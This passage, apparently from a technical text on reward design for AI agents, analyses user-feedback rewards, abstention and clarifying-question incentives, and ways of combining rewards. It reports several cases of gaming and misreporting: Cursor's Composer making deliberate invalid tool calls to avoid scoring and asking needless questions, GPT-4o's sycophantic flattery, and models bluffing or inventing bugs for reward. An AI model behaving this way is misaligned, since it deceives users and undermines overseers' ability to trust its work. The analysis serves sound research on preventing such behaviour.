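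Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. A gap of 0.25 is a real but modest loss. On the usual scale for such reward models, it means that the helpfulness model gives the original version's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred.

People tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. So with the larger weight, the chatbot also began to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and it said goodbye repeatedly when one user typed gibberish.

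The farewells probably explain little of the rise in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the extra farewells would account for only about 7% of the 28% gain. Most of the gain more likely came from a general change in tone, as the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The test measured only hearts, so it doesn't show whether the cheerfulness made users better off.

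Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the smaller weight and consider that version a healthy balance. But its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and both versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Asking fewer questions would be worrying in a coding agent given an ambiguous request. They suggest counting P[Love] only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, so that the chatbot could say goodbye where it fits but not in answer to a greeting.

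### Four biases in the signals

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *CharacterFlywheel*, a later paper from Meta that describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that such models are unsuitable as direct optimisation targets in online reinforcement learning, and named four biases.

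Two of the biases favour certain kinds of reply. Users often don't give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to favour flattery and farewells. Both biases fit what happened to the chatbot trained on hearts.

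The other two come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions from the use alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. Its predictions can also depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

These last two should do less direct harm when training compares several replies to the same prompt, because the replies share the same history and a bonus that depends only on the history cancels out. But both can make a reward model look much better than it is. P[Love]'s 85% came from comparing replies in different conversations, and some of that accuracy may come from recognising conversations in which people send hearts. Its accuracy at comparing replies to the same prompt, which is what training needs, could be considerably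 lower.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on separate conversations can rank replies to the same prompt, and found that accuracy fell by only 3%. They built the training data by randomly keeping one reply from each pair of good and bad replies. This made every prompt equally likely to have a good or a bad label, which removed the shortcut that Nie and colleagues describe.

Rewarding an agent whenever the user continues the conversation can also reward failure. One engineer in the Qwen Team's data, for example, sent the same command three times because the agent kept getting it wrong.

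Nie and colleagues still use two of the signals, continued conversation and thumbs-ups. They generate several replies to each prompt and use these signals to help rank them and choose the best for training. The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies. The two Meta papers' methods are more alike than their conclusions suggest, because the heart-trained chatbot also learned from the best of four sampled replies. The larger difference is that P[Love] was itself a reward over roughly 10,000 training steps.

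Nie and colleagues describe the four biases but don't measure how much each one matters, so the evidence for them is thin. The paper also can't show whether users benefited, because its stated goal is engagement. The best versions raised the measure of how many people engaged by 8.8% and the measure of how much they engaged by 19.4%, but either increase could come from impulsive use or from use that people value.

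### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

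OpenAI had reason to expect this signal to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The company did not report results for a version trained without that data, so it is unclear how much the data contributed.

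OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well.

That live test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward used largely the same kinds of evidence, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on the test. The testers' unease was more independent of the reward. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the live tests look good.

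OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would address the gap between liking a reply now and approving of it later, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to model. Also, users who never discover that a flattering answer misled them would remain satisfied.

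### Learning from engineers' replies

The Qwen Team used a richer signal from a more expert group, senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The team treated each message an engineer sent as possible feedback on what the assistant had just done. This feedback could be explicit, such as "No, revert it", or implicit, such as describing the same requirement again in different words.

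A language model labelled each round, meaning one message from the engineer and the assistant's full response, by whether the engineer's next message was positive, negative or neutral about the assistant. The model had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral if the message was ambiguous. A separate label recorded whether the engineer was being fair, so an objection to correctly executed instructions would count as negative but unreasonable.

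The data covered 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 rounds. Of the rounds after the opening request in each trajectory, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When the assistant did well, engineers usually just moved on to the next task.

Complaints are also clearer than other replies. The labelling model gave high confidence to 82% of the negative labels but only 19% of the neutral ones. In the team's published examples, many complaints come from people who have just tried the result, such as an engineer who can't find the new delete button. Much of the praise approves a plan, as in "do it", before anyone knows whether the plan works.

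| What the engineers complained about | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Errors in carrying out the task | 56.6% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 21.1% |
| Leaving something out | 8.9% |
| Doing more than the engineer asked | 6.3% |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% |
| Poor communication | 2.1% |

The last three rows include user experience problems that a test suite would miss. One engineer complained that the assistant stopped after every sentence, and another asked why it had overwritten an old file.

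The labelling model judged 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because the model often couldn't check whether a complaint was correct. The team had removed the assistant's reasoning and most of its tool output before labelling. The team also points out that the model labelled 60.8% of rounds in failed trajectories negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the model also labelled the outcomes, so this mainly shows that its labels are consistent.

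### Training on approved and rejected spans

The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. Plain fine-tuning teaches the agent to imitate everything the assistant wrote, good or bad. Reweighted fine-tuning does the same but weights approved passages at 1.2, neutral ones at 1.0 and rejected ones at 0.8.

The third method, Span-KTO, can push the agent away from rejected work. A span is the assistant's whole response to one request. For each approved or rejected span $S$, the method compares how likely the agent in training and the frozen starting model are to produce it:

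$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is one token (a piece of text), $x$ is the context, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. If $r(S)$ is positive, the agent has become more likely to write that span. Leaving out the constants that weight the two cases, training minimises

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(S) - z]\big) & \text{if the engineer approved} \\ -\sigma\big(-\beta\,[r(S) - z]\big) & \text{if the engineer objected} \end{cases}$$

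where $z$ is a running average of $r$ over recent spans, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Approved spans become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because the curve flattens at both ends, the method stops pushing hard once a span is already far from the average. The agent still imitates neutral spans in the ordinary way.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks.

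| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Span-KTO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | – | – | 7.8 |
| Aone-bench, an internal set of engineering tasks | 14.8% | 28.1% | 13.3 |
| OctoBench, on following a coding tool's instructions | 62.3% | 67.4% | 5.1 |

(The fifth is SWE-bench Pro.) Reweighting gained only one point on SWE-bench Verified, though it nearly matched Span-KTO on OctoBench. Its results also depended heavily on the weight given to rejected spans. Averaged over the three SWE-bench sets, plain fine-tuning scored 41.8%. Lowering the weight to 0.8 raised this to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 gave 35.1% and discarding the rejected spans gave 37.2%. A response that an engineer rejects may still contain a lot of competent code, so discarding it can waste useful examples.

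Span-KTO faces a related problem, because an objection to one bad edit lowers the probability of every step in the response, including the good ones. Its results also depend on $\beta$. The best setting averaged 47.8% on the three SWE-bench sets, and doubling $\beta$ reduced that to 43.8%. The team chose the setting and checkpoint with the best benchmark scores, which probably inflates the results somewhat, but the gain on Aone-bench is too large to attribute to that selection alone.

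The agent also behaved better when it failed. A judge scored its conduct on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 on the six kinds of complaint. On tasks it didn't solve, the agent scored 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication than after plain fine-tuning, because it made fewer pointless retries and explained the obstacle more clearly. On solved tasks, the improvements were between 0.5% and 6.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent trained with Span-KTO solved more tasks and so the two agents' unsolved tasks differed. The result is still encouraging, since efficiency and communication together made up only 7% of the complaints and the pass-or-fail tests don't reward either. The team didn't report whether engineers preferred working with the new agent.

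The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on the engineers' replies. It argues that such a model would be a fixed and incomplete summary of what users want, and a stronger agent would learn to exploit it. Training on recorded conversations avoids part of this risk, because the agent can't try thousands of new replies to find which ones score highest. The team has no experiment comparing the two approaches, but the chatbot trained on heart reactions is a fair example of what it hoped to avoid. Recorded conversations offer less protection if a company keeps collecting reactions to each new version and training on them, as Cursor does with live use of its coding agent.

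### When users can judge the work

The Qwen Team calls user feedback relatively robust because people judge by actual usefulness. This is plausible for its engineers, who knew what they wanted, could run the code, and often replied after seeing whether it worked. A friendly summary didn't help an assistant that claimed to have added a delete button but hadn't.

People who ask a chatbot a factual question are less able to judge the answer, because they usually ask what they don't already know. Han and colleagues found that users send hearts to factual answers they perceive as correct, which may partly explain why P[Love] was poor at recognising facts. Experts have the same difficulty when a fault is hidden. A senior engineer may approve code with a security hole that nobody finds for a year, and people may keep an edit only because nobody has looked at it closely.

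Users are also poor judges when a reply changes the standard they judge by, as with the people who came away more certain that they were in the right. Some replies also harm people who don't rate them. The other person in a quarrel never rates the chatbot, and the customer who receives a file with wrong dates may never meet the developer who gave the repair a thumbs-up.

A designer can therefore give more weight to verdicts that users give after trying the result, and to specific complaints over general praise. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that even a small amount of data beyond users' behavior on the platform can help show whether engagement reflects value. A complaint can also improve the reward in other conversations. If a developer reports that the dates are still wrong for customers in Japan, the designer can add Japanese dates to the tests, so that the reward penalizes the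 same fault even when a user would never have noticed it.

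## Rewarding an agent for asking, abstaining or not acting

An agent can show no suggestion, admit that it doesn't know, or ask the user a question before acting. Every reward function assigns a value to these choices, often unintentionally. Suppose a developer reports broken dates and the agent ends its attempt by asking which format the customers expect. If the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, the question earns 0, the same as a wrong repair. A guess has some chance of earning 1, so training favours guessing.

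Rewarding an agent for holding back, whether by asking, abstaining or not acting, brings verifiability, fidelity and user experience into conflict. It is easy to verify that the agent held back but hard to verify that it was right to, because nobody sees what it would otherwise have done. For the reward to be faithful to the goal, holding back must earn more than a bad action and less than a good one. How much it should earn within that range depends partly on user experience, since interruptions bother some people more than others.

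### A threshold for showing a suggestion

Cursor's editor includes a model called Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion. The developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If $p$ is the chance that the developer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

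$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is more than 25%, so a model that maximises reward shows those suggestions and no others. For any other threshold $t$, the designer can pay $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection:

$$(1-t)\,p - t\,(1-p) = p - t$$

Choosing $t$ means deciding how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion makes up for, which is three at $t = 25\%$ and one at $t = 50\%$. If rejections carry no penalty, $t$ is zero and the model should always show a suggestion.

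The model never has to output $p$. Jain contrasts Cursor's approach with that of GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model that writes the suggestions, to produce fewer bad ones. The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. Size is probably included because a model could otherwise raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only closing brackets.

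The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the reduction came almost entirely from suggestions they would have rejected. That is a clear gain in user experience, although acceptance is still a proxy, since a developer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

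### Why a reward without a penalty teaches guessing

The same algebra applies to answering questions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-k$. An agent with a chance $p$ of being right should answer when $p - k(1-p) > 0$, which means

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know".

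OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The table shows what each would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Penalty $k$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
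|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The model that guesses scores higher only if the penalty for an error is close to zero, and a penalty of 0.05 is enough to put it behind the other model. But with a penalty of 1, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, so a penalty can also train an agent not to answer at all.

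Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with how benchmarks affect developers' choices between models and methods. In reinforcement learning, the reward trains the model directly. Suppose a group of four attempts contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers, and only the right answer earns 1. The average reward is 0.25, so training discourages the abstention as much as each wrong answer. If the group contains no right answer, every attempt earns 0 and nothing changes, so this reward can discourage abstaining but never encourage it.

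### Training a model to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong one. If a group of four responses to the same question has one abstention and three wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and training encourages it. If the other three answers are right, the average is 0.75, so the abstention scores below average and training discourages it. The same reward of 0 therefore encourages the model to abstain only on questions it can't answer.

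They trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and also tried scoring abstentions at −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents. The second column shows the result of applying the threshold rule to each reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
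| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the threshold, as the rule predicts. From the second row to the fourth, wrong answers fall by half and right answers fall by 3.7 points. From the fourth row to the fifth, right answers fall by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6, which is a worse trade for many uses. The rule predicts this too, since the extra questions the model declines should be ones it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

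Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention were worth half a right answer, the model in the last row would score higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward changes the model's behaviour, but it can't establish how cautious a model should be.

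They also tried to reward abstaining only when the model didn't know the answer. They sampled 256 answers to each question from the starting model, labelled the question as unknown if all 256 were wrong, and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those questions. Adding this to the three-level reward lowered the average score across four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest the labels went out of date as the model learned.

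### How a bad verifier makes an agent go silent

A language model checked the answers for the results in the table. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based verifier, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A likely reason is that the rules rejected many correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct answer can fail an exact match because the reference list lacks its wording.

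The threshold rule shows why this does so much damage. Let $q$ be the chance that the verifier passes a right answer and $f$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The agent is paid for passing, so it should answer when $pq + (1-p)f > t$, or

$$p > \frac{t - f}{q - f}$$

The denominator is $J$, which Rad and colleagues used to predict whether a noisy verifier is still useful for training. Suppose the verifier never passes a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones. If $t$ is 50%, the agent would need to be more than 100% sure of an answer to justify giving it, so it should never answer.

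Milder errors in the check matter when the designer wants a cautious agent. The example check from earlier, which passes 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, leaves a threshold of 50% unchanged but raises a threshold of 75% to 81%. At a threshold of 90%, even an agent that is certain of its answer only breaks even by giving it. False negatives therefore also give an agent that can abstain a reason to stop trying.

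### When honest work pays less than a bluff

A verifier cannot confirm some claims. For example, no finite set of tests can show that a program has no bugs, though a single failing test can show that it has one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a reward function has to accept such claims without proof. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. If the model reports a bug, it must supply an input on which the function fails.

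| The model's answer | Reward if the function has a bug | Reward if the function is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | $b$ (a bluff) | $b$ |
| "Buggy", with an input that exposes a bug | $r$ | Impossible |
| "Buggy", with an input that doesn't | 0 | 0 |

On a buggy function, the bluff always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the model finds a working input, which happens with probability $p$. Honesty should therefore survive training when

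$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of the coding models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$, and rewarding the two answers equally would have trained the model to bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above it ended in a collapse of honesty. Honesty also survived in some runs slightly below it, because practice made the honest attempts more successful. To isolate that effect, they compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but only with the checker could the model increase its reward by getting better at finding proof. On one puzzle task with $pr/b$ at 0.95, honesty dipped in all four runs with the checker and then recovered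 to between 68% and 85%, but it collapsed in all four runs with the lottery.

Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. When $pr/b$ was 2, the two coding models recognised correct functions about as often after training as before. When it was 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74% before training. The large reward for finding bugs had taught them to report bugs that weren't there. These figures come from one run per model at each setting.

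The same analysis covers abstention, where "I don't know" is the answer with a certain reward. A model that is right a share $p$ of the time should keep answering if the penalty for errors is below $p/(1-p)$. For the mathematics model, which was right 70% of the time, that limit is 2.3. The model stopped answering almost entirely in both runs with a penalty of about 9, but kept answering in a single run with a penalty of about 3.

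The penalties in the earlier table assume that the agent can already tell easy questions from hard ones. A penalty of 9 is correct for an agent that should answer only when it is 90% sure, but an agent that can't yet tell the difference may learn that answering lowers its reward on average. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting training with lenient scoring and making it stricter once the model has improved. On their harder logic puzzles, models trained in this order ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models scored strictly from the start. They didn't test this order on abstention, and all of their models were small.

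Coding agents constantly make unverifiable claims, such as "I checked the other exports and they are fine." Writing this takes almost no effort, so rewarding it without evidence encourages the agent to make the claim without checking.

### Training Composer on live use

Cursor applies a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

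1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the agent.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts the model.
4. The new version runs through a set of evaluations, including Cursor's own benchmark, to catch anything that has become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the data comes from the version being trained. The main reason for using live data is that people are harder to simulate than computers, so an agent trained on simulated users also learns the simulation's mistakes.

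In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and the reward probably measures something close to them, so they are weaker evidence of benefit than gains on an independent measure would be.

Composer also found two ways to avoid being scored. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail and avoided the negative reward.

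Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less common. Other behavior must become more common in their place, and this can include broken calls, because training excluded them and so never discouraged them. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Scoring them at 0 would not have been enough, since 0 is still better than −0.6, but a score of −1 makes a genuine attempt the better choice again.

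The second exploit is harder to fix because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. With the same scores as before, an edit with a chance $p$ of being good earns $2p - 1$ on average and a question earns 0, so the agent earns more by asking whenever $p$ is below 50%.

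Cursor wants the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But this reward never made asking less attractive than a risky edit, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but it doesn't give the new formula. One option is a small penalty for each question. A penalty of 0.2 would lower the threshold for editing from 50% to 40%, but it would apply to useful questions as well as evasive ones.

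By contrast, Meta's chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions after it was trained to earn hearts. Neither company set out to change how often its model asked questions, but each reward still encouraged or discouraged asking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is plausible when an agent breaks their code, but less convincing for the second exploit, in which the agent asks a needless question and the user has no edit to reject.

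### What a question is worth

A better reward would score a question by what happens after the user answers it. *CLEAT* (2026) defines the value of a question as

$$g_\pi(h, z) = Q^\pi(h, z) - V^\pi(h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is the information to ask for. The average reward is $Q^\pi$ if the agent asks for $z$ first, and $V^\pi$ if it continues as it normally would, which may include asking questions. The method estimates the difference by running the same task both ways.

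In the date example, suppose the agent can't tell whether the customers expect the day or the month first, and has a 60% chance of guessing correctly. If a good repair earns 1 and a bad one −1, the expected reward for guessing is 0.2. If the user's answer would raise the chance of a good repair to 95%, the expected reward rises to 0.9, so asking adds 0.7. If a settings file already shows the format and the agent is 95% sure, the same question adds almost nothing. Because the agent is also rewarded for the better repair, a penalty of 0.2 per question would now deter it from asking in the second case but not in the first.

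Other methods reward a question for the information it yields. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the agent earns a reward for its final answer and another for each question. The question reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate model gives to the correct answer. That model is frozen, so the reward doesn't drift as the agent changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also rewards information gained from a simulated user. These rewards are easier to calculate than the full difference between asking and carrying on, but they can overvalue a question whose answer the agent would have found by itself.

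In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from real software issues, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions before the agent started work. Its reward favoured questions about the kinds of information that had mattered most for success, such as error messages, and questions that a user could plausibly answer. "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" may be relevant, but few people who report a bug could answer it.

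The agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete issues with the trained model's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's. The trained model asked 3.0 questions per issue, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse by filling the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

Sometimes the agent should look for the answer before it asks. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the size of some boots but can't remember the order number. One agent asked for the email address and order number sixteen times. After training, it looked up the account from the customer's name and postcode, found the order and made the change.

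The agent was trained by pausing an attempt at one step, trying eight different questions, continuing from each, and favouring the question that led to more of the evidence the task required. The training used search queries on factual questions, but it carried over to customer service, where the agent completed more than twice as many retail tasks while asking fewer questions. Learning when to stop was harder than learning what to ask. People were also an unreliable guide to the best question, since two raters agreed on only 68% of the pairs they both judged, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

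All of these results come from simulated users, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to spare real people effort. In the software study, GPT-5 played the user and could see the complete issue, so it always knew the missing details, and it never lost patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses patience by training one version of its assistant with a simulated user who may stop answering at an unknown point, which should encourage the assistant to ask its most valuable question first. Researchers who use simulated users still have to assume how quickly real developers lose patience, and Cursor's live training shows that measuring this on real users brings its own problems.

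### Telling the agent the price

No single confidence threshold for answering will suit every situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about the load limit of a lift could kill someone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Deducting 3 points for an error and giving 0 for "I don't know" would create the same incentive.

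There is some evidence that models respond to instructions that state how their answers are scored. GPT-5-mini is slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it abstains so often, but it becomes the more accurate of the two when given such instructions.

The same idea could help with clarifying questions. A developer who is about to leave for lunch could tell the agent to make its best guess, while another could ask it to check before touching anything important. To train for this, the designer would state a penalty for asking that varies between tasks and apply it when calculating the reward. The agent would still need to estimate its own chance of success reasonably well. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing that by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across a range of stated thresholds, which avoids asking the model how confident it is.

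## Combining several rewards in one training run

The designer of the date-export agent now has several rewards: the repaired tests, a judge's score for the size of the change, a penalty for needless questions and perhaps some signals from users. The training algorithm needs a single score for each attempt, so the designer has to decide how to combine them. A poor choice can make good individual rewards ineffective, because an agent that scores high enough on one of them may neglect the rest.

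### Five ways to combine rewards

The usual method is a weighted sum, which Meta used for the chatbot it trained on users' heart reactions. For a coding agent, let $T$ be 1 if the repaired tests pass and 0 if they fail. Let $M$ be a score from 0 to 1 for keeping the change small and asking no needless questions. The weighted sum is $T + wM$, where $w$ is the weight on $M$. A *gate* counts $M$ only when the task succeeds, for instance $T(1 + wM)$.

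| | $T$ | $M$ | Sum, $w = 0.5$ | Sum, $w = 1.5$ | Gate, $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A (special-cases the tests) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Result B (clean repair) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Result C (sprawling repair) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum ranks C above A only if $w$ is below 1, while the gate does so at any weight. But the sum can train the agent to treat users better even on tasks it can't solve. Under the gate, all attempts in a group of eight failures score zero, so the agent learns nothing from the difference between one that pestered the user and one that didn't. The gate also depends heavily on the tests, since Result A gets the full 2.5 if they wrongly pass it.

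A third method sets a limit and lets a price enforce it. Suppose the designer wants at most half a question per task on average. The reward is $T - \lambda n$, where $n$ is the number of questions, and after each update the price $\lambda$ changes to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar{n} - 0.5)\big)$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the recent average and $\alpha$ sets the speed. If the agent averages two questions and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the price rises by 0.15 at each update until the agent asks less. The designer chooses a limit that is easy to explain, and doesn't have to say how many questions a repair is worth, as the threshold rule requires. Cursor did something similar by hand when it adjusted Composer's reward until the rate of edits stabilised. The limit applies only to the average, though, so the agent could ask ten questions in one session and none in the next nineteen.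 The price also reacts late, which can make behaviour swing back and forth. If no policy can meet the limit, the price keeps rising until it swamps the task reward.

A strict order of priority compares attempts on task success first and uses manners only to break ties. A sum that weights manners by $w$ below 1 gives the same order for single attempts that pass or fail, but not always for policies compared by their average reward. With $w = 0.5$, a policy that solves 80% of tasks with perfect manners earns 1.3, and one that solves 90% with terrible manners earns 0.9. A strict order would choose the second policy, and would give up any amount of user experience for one more solved task in a thousand. Strict ordering therefore suits safety limits better than two qualities that users would trade against each other. If task success is a fine-grained score, ties are rare, so the manners reward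 rarely affects the comparison.

The last method uses separate prompts for each reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes training one model on safety prompts, human-values prompts and general prompts, each with its own reward model. *STAIF* (2026) also separates training on preferences from training on constraints that a program can check. The designer no longer has to put different kinds of scores on one scale, but the mix of prompts implicitly weights the rewards, and the agent never learns from a case where two rewards conflict. Xu found that slightly changing the safety reward model shifted scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. Xu compared one model per condition, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of these shifts.

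### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose training could produce any of three agents.

| | Tasks solved | Sessions the user finds pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 90% | 40% |
| Balanced | 65% | 60% |
| Careful | 50% | 90% |

No weighting makes Balanced the best. If solved tasks get weight $w$ and pleasant sessions get $1 - w$, Balanced beats Hasty only when $w$ is below 0.44 and beats Careful only when $w$ is above 0.67. Raising one of the weights during training doesn't help, since the total reward at any moment is still a weighted sum.

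This doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about averages, because an agent that behaves like Hasty in half its sessions and like Careful in the other half averages 70% and 65%, which is better than Balanced on both counts. But a user wants a solved task and a pleasant session at the same time. Hasty can deliver both in at most 40% of sessions, Careful in at most 50% and the mixture in at most 45%, while Balanced could do so in up to 60%. Balanced could therefore score highest under a reward given only when both happen.

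In the example, Hasty and Careful tie when $w$ is about 0.56, so a tiny change in the weight near that point changes which agent is best. In Xu's general analysis of such jumps, the value of the best policy changes smoothly with the reward, but the best policy itself can change abruptly when several actions tie. Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness smooths the jump, but it also makes the agent sometimes choose worse actions.

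### An agent trained for three rewards at once

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, added three rewards together to train an agent that asks questions well.

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Productivity | 1 for a completed task |
| Proactivity | +0.05 if every question is easy to answer, −0.1 for each medium-effort question, −0.5 for each high-effort one |
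| Personalisation | +0.05 for keeping to the user's preference, a penalty for breaking it |

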